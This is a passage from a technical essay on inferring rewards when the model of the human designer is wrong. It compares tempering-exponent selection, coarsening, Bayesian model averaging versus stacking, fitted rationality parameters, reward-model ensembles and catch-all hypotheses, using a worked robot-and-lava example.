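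SafeBayes found the right number of inputs quickly. It needed about twice as much data as ordinary Bayes does with a correct model, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. In a simpler version with polynomial curves, it chose an exponent of about 0.4 after 100 observations. In the main experiment, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct.

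Tempering helped in this experiment because the nearest model had the correct weights and was wrong only about the noise. The standard posterior was slow to concentrate on that simple model because a mixture of complicated models could predict the easy points very precisely, and tempering made it concentrate sooner. This is consistent with the result that tempering doesn't move the centre of a posterior. In the lava example the nearest hypothesis is "harmless", so concentrating on it sooner doesn't help. Grünwald and van Ommen also call their setup an evil choice, and leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

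### Matching information and calibrating coverage

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, test three other methods against SafeBayes. The first, by Holmes and Walker, is based on how much an observation should change the system's beliefs. If real observations change them more than the model predicts, the exponent should reduce the change.

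To measure the change, the method compares the slope of the log posterior with the slope of the log prior, squares the difference and averages it over the prior. Tempering multiplies the difference in slopes by η, so the measured information gain grows with η². Setting the average gain on real data equal to the gain the model predicts gives

η = √(expected gain if the fitted model were true ÷ average gain on the real data).

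If the gain from real observations is four times the expected gain, η is 0.5. Calculating η takes little computing time because it needs only one fitted model and the observed data. In a related method, Lyddon and colleagues choose η so that the posterior is about as wide as the spread of estimates from randomly reweighting the data.

Syring and Martin's method adjusts the exponent η to bring the coverage of 95% credible regions close to 95%. A 95% credible region is a set of values to which the posterior gives 95% probability, and its coverage is how often such regions would contain the right value if the study were repeated many times. The algorithm simulates these repetitions with the bootstrap, drawing new datasets of the same size from the observed data with replacement. It computes the 95% region for each dataset at the current η, then counts how many regions contain the best estimate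 from the original data. If fewer than 95% do, it lowers η to widen the regions, and if more do, it raises η. It repeats this until the percentage settles.

All of these methods can work when the only error is in the spread. If a model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 2, an exponent of (1/2)², or 0.25, corrects the posterior completely. In simulations of this kind, Wu and Martin found that every method did well when the error was small. As the error grew, coverage fell for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's method, while the other two stayed at 95%.

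They then tried two harder problems. The first was a linear regression that assumed constant noise, although the noise depended strongly on an input. The second was a medical study meant to estimate how large an improvement on a clinical measure must be before patients feel better. It used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no answers, but the real curve had a quite different shape. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% regions in the most severe version of each problem.

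| Method | Wrong noise, 100 observations | Wrong noise, 400 | Wrong curve, 100 | Wrong curve, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |

When the assumed noise was wrong, Syring and Martin's method was clearly the best. It chose exponents of about 0.54, while Lyddon and colleagues' method chose exponents that averaged 2.45 with 100 observations, which made the overconfidence worse. All four methods had the same average estimation error, because tempering hardly moves the centre of the posterior.

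With the wrong curve, every method failed, and more data made things worse because the regions shrank around a wrong answer. Even the bootstrap can't detect this, because it checks whether regions contain the model's own best estimate, which was also wrong. For Alice and her layovers, the same method would produce regions that reliably contain the faulty model's $3 rather than her true $5.

Replacing the likelihood helped when tempering it did not. Wu and Martin replaced the logistic model with a score that counts the patients a threshold misclassifies. With this score and 400 observations, Syring and Martin's method reached 96% coverage, using intervals nearly three times as long. SafeBayes reached only 62% with the same score.

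Computing time is another obstacle. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, needed an exponent for a model of how word meanings change over time, where a single fit can take hours. SafeBayes refits the model for every observation and every exponent, and the bootstrap method refits it for every resampled dataset. Zafar and Nicholls instead simulated data from the tempered posterior and chose the lowest exponent at which the real data did not fit suspiciously worse than the simulated data. This improved predictions in all their examples, though they say it is easy to construct cases where it fails. Computing time also matters for inverse reward design, where even a single likelihood takes a lot of computation.

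### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive an exponent from an assumption about how wrong the model is. They assume that the model produced an ideal, unobserved dataset and that the observed data are a corrupted copy of it, whereas ordinary Bayes assumes that the model produced exactly the data observed. The system then conditions only on the two datasets being close.

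"Close" means that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequencies in the observed data and those in the ideal data is below some limit. Since nobody knows the right limit, the method gives it an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The less corruption the builder expects, the larger she sets a.

The resulting posterior is close to a tempered one. In Miller and Dunson's coin example, the only change to the usual formula is that an effective number of observations replaces n:

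effective number = 1/(1/n + 1/a).

Dividing the effective number of observations by n gives the weight of each observation, which is the exponent η = 1/(1 + n/a). When n is much smaller than a, η is close to one. As n grows, η falls, and the effective number nη approaches a but never exceeds it.

In the coin example, a scientist wants to know whether a coin is fair but suspects that recording errors have shifted the proportion of heads by about 0.02. This suggests a = 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. If 51% of the recorded flips are heads, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is unfair approaches 1 as flips accumulate, while the coarsened posterior still favours a fair coin. If 56% are heads, which is more than the expected errors can explain, the coarsened posterior also favours an unfair coin.

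For the lava example, take a = 1.

| Silent proxies | η | P(harmful) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | go round |
| 3 | 0.25 | 16.1% | go round |
| 10 | 0.09 | 11.9% | go round |
| as many as you like | approaches 0 | approaches 10% | go round |

With a fixed exponent of 0.25, the robot crosses at the fifth proxy, but with coarsening it never crosses, because the probability of harm stays above 10% and the robot crosses only when it is below 9.1%.

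The exponent only approximates the coarsened posterior, and three observations are very few for an approximation. The exact posterior is easy to work out here. When every observed proxy is silent and a = 1, the chance that an ideal dataset counts as close equals the proportion of its proxies that are silent. That proportion averages 0.9 if lava is harmless and 0.1 if it is harmful, however many proxies there are. The exact odds are therefore always 9:1 in favour of harmless, so P(harmful) stays at 10% and the robot still goes round the lava.

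The margin is thin, though, because the robot stays cautious forever only if a is below about 1.05. At a = 2, the tempered posterior gives a 6.7% probability of harm after three proxies, and the robot crosses. The builder can't tell from the proxies which value is right. A builder could reason that if lava is harmful, the model expects 10% of proxies to leave it out, so a designer who always leaves it out has corrupted the data by a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. Setting 1/a to 2.3 keeps P(harmful) above 28%. But a builder who picks that figure has already guessed that the designer may leave lava out regardless of what she wants.

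Coarsening also discounts all the evidence equally, whether or not the model is right. With a = 1, the system never learns more from all the proxies together than it would normally learn from one. If ten drafts correctly penalised dirt, and each favoured "she dislikes dirt" by 9:1, the system would still give a 12% probability to the opposite. Miller and Dunson say the method's main disadvantage is that the posterior is wider than it needs to be when the model is better than expected.

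### Exponents that settle, vanish or become infinite

Coarsening sets the exponent by a formula, but methods that pick it from data can give strange results as the data grow. Ray and colleagues (2026) ran five tuning methods on simulated regressions with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times, except for SafeBayes at the largest size, which they ran only 100 times because it was slow. The simulated outcome depended on three inputs, and the misspecified model left out the one with the largest effect.

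Besides SafeBayes, the comparison included two methods that predict each observation from all the others. One scores the predictions by squared error, and the other by the log of the predicted probability. A variant of the second method uses a simplified posterior. The last method fits the model on 70% of the data and tests it on the other 30%.

| Tuning method | Exponent when the model is wrong | Exponent when the model is correct |
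|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | settles at a constant | settles at a constant |
| Leave one out, squared error | settles at a constant | settles at a constant |
| Leave one out, log probability (both versions) | shrinks roughly as 1/n | infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinks roughly as n^−0.63 |
| 70–30 split | infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinks roughly as n^−0.61 | infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinks roughly as n^−0.63 |

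An infinite exponent puts all the probability on the best-fitting value, which in the lava example would mean certainty that lava is harmless. Depending on the sample, a builder who used the 70–30 split could get that or a result that almost ignores the data. Ray and colleagues also tested the methods on survey data about the wages of 28,155 men. With subsamples of 5,000, the leave-one-out method scored by log probability chose an infinite exponent every time, including with models that left out an important term. SafeBayes chose values close to 1.

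The shape of a tempered posterior depends on how fast the exponent η shrinks as the number of observations n grows, because the posterior is about as wide as an ordinary one based on ηn observations. If η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, ηn grows without limit, and the posterior narrows to a normal curve around the maximum likelihood estimate, though more slowly than usual. If η shrinks like 1/n, ηn stops growing, so the posterior stops narrowing and its shape continues to depend on the prior. Coarsening does this by design, since its exponent is close to a/n when n is large.

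The second threshold, 1/√n, concerns the posterior mean. The prior pulls the mean away from the maximum likelihood estimate by an amount on the order of 1/(ηn), while the estimate has a random error on the order of 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, the random error is about 0.01 in suitable units. At η = 0.1, the prior's pull is about 0.001, which is negligible. At η = 0.01, which is 1/√n, the pull and the random error are about equal. At η = 0.001, the pull is about 0.1, ten times the random error, so the mean no longer behaves like the maximum likelihood estimate. The exponent must fall below 1/√n before the prior has much effect on the system's best guess, and it must shrink as fast as 1/n for that effect to persist as the number of observations grows.

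Part of the instability comes from tuning η for prediction, because predictions barely depend on η once the sample is moderately large. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that the exponent that predicts best is then not well defined. When they chose η by leaving out one observation at a time, they mostly got zero or infinity in small samples. In larger samples, the chosen values moved away from zero. Their proof doesn't cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate.

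Lee and colleagues reply that this result assumes the sample used for fitting grows, while in many applications it stays small. They split the data in two, fit tempered posteriors to the first part, score each exponent by how well its posterior predicts the second, and multiply the score by a prior over exponents. This does give a proper posterior for η, because the second part of the data measures how well each exponent performs. Scoring the held-out observations one at a time suits prediction, while scoring them as a single block favours exponents whose posterior covers the best-fitting parameter value. If the first part stays fixed while the second grows, evidence about η accumulates. The resulting posteriors outperformed ordinary Bayes on simulated data.

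### A single designer and a few proxies

Reward inference lacks most of what these methods need. A designer may write only one proxy, and the system never observes the true reward. With one proxy, SafeBayes scores every exponent on the same prediction, made from the prior alone, so all exponents tie. It then breaks the tie by taking the largest, η = 1. The bootstrap can only draw the same proxy again, and a method that leaves out one observation has none left to fit.

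With three silent proxies, the methods do give answers, but the answers are bad. The SafeBayes total is lowest at η = 1 (1.66, compared with 2.77 at η = 0.25 and 3.61 at η = 0), so SafeBayes chooses ordinary Bayes. Holmes and Walker's method needs a continuous unknown, but a version for two candidates could use the squared change in the log odds. Any proxy changes the log odds by ln 9 in one direction or the other, so the real and expected gains are equal, and η is again 1. In Syring and Martin's method, every resampled dataset consists of three silent proxies, so every region contains "harmless". Coverage is therefore 100%, above the 95% target, and the algorithm raises η without limit. If Lee and colleagues' method uses one proxy for fitting and two for scoring, the block score is higher at η = 1 (0.73) than at η = 0.25 (0.52), which again favours trusting the model.

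All of these methods score the exponent by how well the system predicts or reproduces more proxies from the same designer. If she treats lava the same way in every proxy, as she does here, they don't reveal an error, and the system can predict her proxies well and still be wrong about what she wants. Coarsening still works with one proxy because the builder sets *a* by judgement.

A researcher could also tune η on other people, whose true rewards are known. The researcher could assign volunteers a goal, collect the proxies they write, and choose the exponent that makes the system's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose half of these people test on lava, as the designer model assumes, and half never think about it. A silent proxy then has probability 0.95 if lava is harmless and 0.55 if it is harmful, a ratio of about 1.7:1. Raising the model's 9:1 ratio to the power 0.25 gives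 about the same value.

Such an exponent depends on the conditions in which the researcher tuned it. Three silent proxies from one of these people also favour "harmless" by about 1.7:1, because those who never think of lava are silent every time. The model's ratio for three proxies is 729:1, so the right exponent is about 0.08. If none of the volunteers ever thought about lava, the right exponent would be zero.

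## Averaging over several models of human rationality

Tempering keeps a single model of the designer and gives it less influence. Model averaging keeps a list of human models, runs the inference under each one and adds up the results:

P(reward | data) = sum over human models m of P(m | data) × P(reward | data, m).

The last factor is the posterior that the system would reach if m were its only model. The other factor is the weight of that model, which also comes from Bayes' rule:

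P(m | data) ∝ P(m) × P(data | m).

Here P(m) is the model's prior probability. P(data | m), the marginal likelihood, is the probability of everything the person did under that model, averaged over the candidate rewards in proportion to their priors. Models that predict the person's behaviour well therefore get more weight. Statisticians call this method Bayesian model averaging. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula.

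The best argument for the method is that it infers how rational a person is instead of guessing. Rather than fixing β at 1 and hoping that is about right, a builder lists several values and uses the person's behaviour to update the probability of each. This requires only Bayes' rule, because the human model is one more unknown to sum over. If one of the listed models is right and the priors are correct, averaging is also optimal.

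Averaging can correct an error that tempering does not. In the example of the person who picked tea 70 times out of 100, a system with β fixed at 1 wrongly concluded, with or without tempering, that the person had no preference. If the system instead gives equal prior probability to β = 1 and β = 0.5, the data shift more than 99.9% of the weight to β = 0.5, and the probability that the person prefers tea is 99.9%.

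### A second designer in the lava example

The system's original model describes a tester, who is silent with probability 0.9 if lava is harmless and 0.1 if it is harmful. The builder adds a second model that describes a forgetful designer, who never considers lava and is silent with probability 0.9 either way. Each model has a prior probability of one half.

After three silent proxies, the marginal likelihood of the tester model is 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.365, and the forgetful model's is 0.729, so the forgetful model gets two thirds of the weight. The tester model implies a 0.14% probability of harm and the forgetful model implies 50%, so the weighted average is 33%. Crossing the lava now has an expected value of −5.3, so the robot goes around it.

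The figure stays near one third however many silent proxies arrive. Once the tester model has practically ruled out harmful lava, both models give the next silence a probability of 0.9, so it doesn't favour either model.

That makes the answer depend permanently on the prior. If the forgetful model starts with probability q, P(harmful) approaches q/(1 + q) as proxies accumulate. With q = 10%, P(harmful) is 9.2% after three proxies, just above the robot's threshold of 9.1%, and crossing has an expected value of −0.02. With any smaller q, the robot eventually crosses. If the builder set q slightly too low, more proxies from this designer won't correct the error.

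A model of a random designer, who is silent half the time whatever she wants, works much less well than the model of a forgetful one. With equal priors, P(harmful) is 12.9% after three silent proxies, so the robot goes round. But the random model gives each silence a probability of only 50%, so it keeps losing weight. The robot crosses after the fourth proxy, and P(harmful) is down to 0.3% after ten.

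The table shows how much depends on the second model's predictions. In every row, that model treats silence as uninformative and has a prior of one half.

| Second designer's chance of silence | P(harmful) after 3 silent proxies | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as the real designer behaves) | 36.7% | 42.6% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 29.2% | 19.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 0.3% | 0% |

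Averaging helps only if the list contains a model that predicts the data at least as well as the faulty one and leads to a different conclusion. At 0.8, the second model is broadly correct about the designer, but it predicts the data slightly worse than the faulty model, which is enough to make the robot cross at the nineteenth proxy.

A list that varies only β does not meet this condition. The random designer is the case β = 0, and under every positive β, a proxy that doesn't mention lava is evidence that lava is harmless. Larger values of β also fit such proxies better. Doubling β raises the tester's likelihood ratio from 9 to 81, and if the original and doubled values have equal priors, ten such proxies put 72% of the weight on the doubled value. Averaging over β would then make the robot more confident that the lava is safe.

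### When every model on the list is wrong

Averaging weights human models in the same way as candidate rewards, so if one model predicts slightly but consistently better than another, its relative weight grows exponentially with the amount of data. Yao and colleagues point out that when none of the models is true, averaging eventually selects the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real process.

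In their example, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and the eight candidate models have means 1 to 8 and the correct variance. The models centred on 3 and 4 have divergences of 0.08 and 0.18 from the true distribution. The log odds between them grow by about 0.1 per observation, so after 100 observations the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1 in favour of 3. The averaged prediction is then centred on 3, although 4 is also close to the true mean, on the other side.

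Bayesian updating can strongly favour one of several equally wrong models by chance. Grünwald and van Ommen show this with a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, a 20% and an 80% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 flips with 55 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 4^10, or about a million to one. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) cites theoretical work showing that the log odds between equally wrong models behave like a random walk in large samples. Biologists have met this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees from genetic sequences, where their methods often assign near-certainty to doubtful trees. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) explains this by showing that Bayesian selection among nearly equally wrong models tends to support one strongly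 and reject the others.

The weights also depend on which models the builder lists. A builder might include ten nearly identical versions of the tester and one forgetful designer, with equal priors. After three silent proxies, P(harmful) is 8.4% and the robot crosses, because the duplicates reduce the forgetful designer's prior to one eleventh. A vague prior on a model's own parameters can also lower that model's weight. In an example from Yao and colleagues, widening such a prior tenfold leaves the parameter estimate almost unchanged but divides the model's weight by about ten.

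Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking instead. It fits each model to all observations but one, records the probability that the model gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for every observation. It then chooses the weights, which must be non-negative and sum to one, that maximise

sum over observations of ln(weighted average of the models' probabilities for that observation).

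Stacking scores the mixture as a whole, so two models with opposite errors can both keep substantial weight. In the example with eight normal distributions, stacking combined several of them and predicted better than model averaging at all but the smallest sample sizes. Adding duplicate models does not change stacking's predictions.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, compared model averaging with stacking on statistical models written by a language model. The language model wrote 250 candidate programs for predicting the annual losses of US counties from each of three natural hazards, and each task had data from 20 counties. Model averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program in every task. Their version of stacking, which penalizes weights that are too far from the averaging weights, split the weight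 between two or three programs. For hurricanes, it gave 76% and 24% to two programs that model averaging had practically ruled out. Both methods predicted losses in ten other counties about equally well, so the data hadn't justified model averaging's near-certainty about one program.

However, stacking does not reliably help a system with only a few proxies. With three silent proxies, the tester model gives each held-out proxy a probability of 0.890 and the forgetful model gives it 0.900. Stacking therefore puts all the weight on the forgetful model, which returns the correct 50%, but it does so because of a difference of only 0.01. If the second model is instead the random designer, stacking puts all the weight on the tester and returns 0.14%, which is worse than the 12.9% from model averaging. Stacking spreads the weight only when different models do best on different observations, and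 here every observation is the same.

### Fitting rationality to each kind of feedback

A simpler approach than listing several human models is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate β from data, separately for each kind of feedback. People may find it easy to compare two routes but hard to steer a robot along a good one, so these two kinds of feedback should not share one β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this approach when most systems used a single default value.

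In the main experiments, a simulated person gave feedback about routes through a grid of coloured tiles, and the reward assigned a value to each colour. The researchers first gave the person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The robot then used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed β = 1 and with an "oracle" that had a perfect model of the person. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot does as well as if it knew the reward, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

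When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05, and the robot did about as well as the oracle. The researchers then gave the people systematic biases, which no β describes exactly. One simulated person undervalued later rewards and paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a route. With demonstrations from this person, regret was 0.37 for the default β, 0.11 for the fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. The standard errors were around 0.1, but fitting β seems to have removed most of the extra regret even though the model had the wrong form.

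Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one. When this optimism was extreme, no combination of reward and β matched their behaviour. The Boltzmann model fitted some very short-sighted people well, but it did so about equally well under every candidate reward, so the robot couldn't tell which reward was the true one.

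The researchers also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They gave people slippery controls to make the demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because β also determines which question is worth asking. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a highly rational person, but comparisons were better when the person was error-prone.

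This method picks one β rather than averaging over several, and it requires people to pursue a reward the researcher already knows. The paper mentions that a system could instead fit β to ordinary feedback by summing over the unknown reward. More recent work learns the human model and the reward together. *MAVRL* (2026) trains a separate likelihood model for each type of feedback alongside a shared representation of the reward, using an approximation instead of the full Bayesian calculation.

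Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead let β vary with the annotator's background. Their β can be zero or negative, and a negative value describes someone who tends to prefer the worse answer. Only the product of β and the reward affects the choice probabilities, so the data can't determine both separately. Liu and colleagues therefore fix one part of the formula for β in advance. The data can then determine the rest, but only relative to what the builder assumed.

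### Errors that persist or depend on the situation

The Boltzmann model treats a person's errors as independent of each other, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person with three walking routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given her goal of getting to work quickly still predicts B on the fifth day, because it doesn't use her past choices to predict her next one.

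Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, with

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy).

Each policy is in effect a separate human model. As the system observes the person's actions, it gives more weight to the policies that match them, and after the person has taken route A for four days, it predicts route A. There are far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate them.

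They tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other human players, although it had learned about each player from less than three minutes of play.

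In these experiments the system was given the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the correct reward from behaviour. They expected their own model to be better at recovering rewards, but left reward inference to later work.

In a simplified version for the lava example, the designer settles once on a habit of mentioning lava or leaving it out. If the habit of silence has the tester's probabilities, only the first silent proxy counts, so P(harmful) stays at 10% and the robot goes round the lava. This removes the overcounting without making the builder choose an exponent, but it still treats the first silence as evidence and assumes that the designer never changes her habit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that several human models, including Laidlaw and Dragan's, assume a policy that is fixed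 over time. Such models would not fit a designer who finds out about lava halfway through her drafts.

People can also be reliable in some situations and careless in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function β(s) of the situation s, so that a route has probability

P(route) ∝ exp(sum over situations on the route of β(s) × reward(s)).

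A person who walks across lava may not mind it (a reward of zero there) or may not notice it (a β of zero there). The person's actions have exactly the same probabilities under both explanations, so one person's behaviour can never show which is right. Lerner solves this by observing several people who want the same thing but have different weaknesses. Lerner reports that the method could recover the parameters of simulated agents in a simple grid, but the larger planned experiments did not take place.

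*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of the task, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop, its own β. Setting β to zero for a feature removes that feature from the likelihood, which represents a person who paid no attention to it. The paper builds on their earlier *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which looks for neglected features in a person's demonstrations and uses different values of β for ordinary demonstrations and those given after the robot has told people what to focus on. In the newer method, the robot discards what the demonstrations implied about neglected features and asks people to compare routes that differ in those features.

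In simulations with 20 combinations of neglected features, the resulting behaviour scored 13.0% higher after five questions than with the standard method. A study with 12 people also found clear gains, both from correcting the robot's beliefs and from telling people which feature to consider. But the researchers told the robot which features it had misjudged, so the study didn't test the detection step.

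Setting β to zero for lava would return the robot in the lava example to 50%, because silence would then be equally likely under both rewards. But this is the random designer model again, and model averaging would soon reject it because it predicts silence only half the time. Merker and colleagues avoid this problem by setting β from a separate diagnosis of what the person neglected, rather than by how well each value predicts the person's choices.

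Other researchers model several kinds of error at once. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, study language models playing three games in which self-interest conflicts with the interests of others. They infer what each player values together with how much it discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, how noisy its choices are, how much it tends to repeat itself and how often it acts at random. Their approach predicted new choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted on one game was somewhat useful for predicting choices in the others. However, the players were not people, and good predictions do not confirm that the inferred values are correct.

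### Changing β for each answer

When people compare answers to train a language model, their reliability can change from one comparison to the next. Horter and colleagues ask a second language model, the judge, to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. They then set

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. A clearly biased choice gets a β near zero and has little effect on the learned reward. The estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so an annotator who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β.

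They tested this on a large set of questions covering 29 cognitive biases, using simulated annotators. Each comparison paired the correct answer with one typical of a bias, and in the main test the annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows the results after training with different mixtures of labels.

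| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the main test, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1. This makes sense, because a reward model with an adjustable scale compensates for a lower β, and the answer most labels favor still gets the higher reward. In a comparison between two answers, each label affects the reward in proportion to its β. One correct label therefore outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times as large as theirs, which weakening every label equally can't achieve.

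The method also worked on a second language model, raising its score from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. In the main test, it caused no significant loss on a separate test of truthfulness. But it depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that the judge recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Much of the useful information therefore came from the judge rather than the annotators, and nobody has yet shown the same effect with real annotators. The lava example would also be hard for a judge, because a proxy that omits lava looks the same whether the designer decided that lava was harmless or forgot about it.

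### Ensembles of reward models

Many systems train several reward models on the same human feedback and average their outputs or check how much they disagree. The members of such an ensemble usually differ in their random starting points or in the sample of data they learn from, but they share one likelihood. In the model-averaging formula, they all belong to the posterior under a single m, so the ensemble does not average over human models.

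An ensemble of reward models can show that there are too few data to settle a question, but it doesn't correct an error in the human model they share. In the example of Alice's layovers, the flawed human model gave $3 instead of $5. Ten reward models that each learned from a different resample of 400 observations would give estimates scattered around $3, with a standard deviation of about $0.20. With 1,600 observations the scatter would halve, so the models would agree more closely on the wrong figure. In the lava example, any number of reward models that learned from the three silent proxies through the tester model would give a 0.14% probability of harm.

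A second human model can also disagree with the first because it corrects the first model's error about Alice. Its posterior is then centred near $5, and the average covers the true figure as long as the second model keeps some weight. A builder can also train a separate ensemble under each human model. Disagreement within an ensemble then reflects a shortage of data, while disagreement between ensembles reflects uncertainty about how the person makes choices.

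## Reserving probability for "none of the above"

Model averaging helps only if at least one of the listed models fits the designer. In case none does, the builder can add a residual hypothesis, which stands for every reward and every human model missing from the list, and give it a prior probability of, say, 10%. If the designer's behaviour fits all the named hypotheses badly, the residual hypothesis gains probability, and the system has a reason to distrust its other conclusions about her.

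Philosophers of science call "none of the above" a catch-all hypothesis. Bayes' rule can update a hypothesis only if the hypothesis assigns a probability to the data, and a catch-all hypothesis doesn't assign one.

### The catch-all in the philosophy of science

The statisticians George Barnard, Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley argued about reserving probability for unlisted hypotheses in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list is complete, and that nobody can write a complete list. Savage replied that anyone can complete it by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" is vague, but thought the approach would work as long as "something else" is improbable. Barnard responded that we do not know the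 probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

Lindley suggested setting aside a small probability ε for unlisted hypotheses and reading every other result as conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1. His objection applies to the robot too. The robot may assign 99.9% probability to lava being harmless, given that one of the listed hypotheses is right, but to decide whether to cross, it also needs a probability that one of them is right.

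The philosopher Abner Shimony took up the catch-all in 1970 to stay open to theories that nobody has proposed yet. According to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), he advised against giving it a numerical prior. The main principle of his 1970 essay, which he later defended against a critic in *Vindication*, is that every seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of winning. He called this the tempering condition, which is unrelated to the tempering exponent.

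In 1992 John Earman described how a catch-all makes room for new theories. When somebody thinks of a new theory, its prior comes out of the catch-all's share, and the priors of the older theories stay the same. Earman worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller priors.

Wenmackers and Romeijn developed this idea with the example of a food inspector in a restaurant. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. This result is 3.2 million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, but even a careless kitchen would produce it only about three times in 10,000. So she thinks of a third explanation, contaminated test strips, which would make the result certain. With equal priors, this explanation is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. If she had given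 all her probability to the first two explanations, the third would have had a prior of zero, and no evidence could have raised it.

In their framework the catch-all has a prior τ and gives the data a probability x, and both stay unknown:

posterior of a named hypothesis = (1 − τ) × prior × likelihood ÷ [(1 − τ) × sum of prior × likelihood over the named hypotheses + τx].

The posterior then has no numerical value. The inspector can still compare two named hypotheses, because their posteriors have the same denominator, which cancels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* recommends such comparisons because nobody can calculate the total probability of the evidence while some alternatives are unspecified. A comparison is enough for choosing between theories, but the robot also has to weigh a gain of 2 against a loss of 20, which requires a numerical probability of harm.

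*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) avoids the catch-all by starting with a class that contains every reasonable hypothesis. Each hypothesis H gets a prior of 2^−K(H), where K(H) is the length of the shortest program that expresses it. This solves the problem formally, but no computer can carry out the full calculation, so a practical system still works with a shorter list.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines several views of consciousness to judge whether AI systems have it. The paper discusses reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X", but says it is unclear how probable such a theory is or what it would predict.

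### Choosing a likelihood for "something else"

The lava example shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose the residual hypothesis starts at 10%, which leaves 45% each for "harmless" and "harmful". Suppose also that it says nothing about lava, so that if it is true, lava has a 50% chance of being harmful. Let x be the probability that it gives to three silent proxies. Its posterior probability is then

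0.1x ÷ (0.1x + 0.3285),

where 0.3285 is what the two named hypotheses contribute, 0.45 × (0.729 + 0.001). As x goes from 0 to 1, this posterior goes from 0 to 23.3%, and the overall probability of harm goes from 0.14% to 11.8%. The robot crosses if x is below about 0.72 and goes round if it is above. Nothing in the phrase "something else" favours one side of that line.

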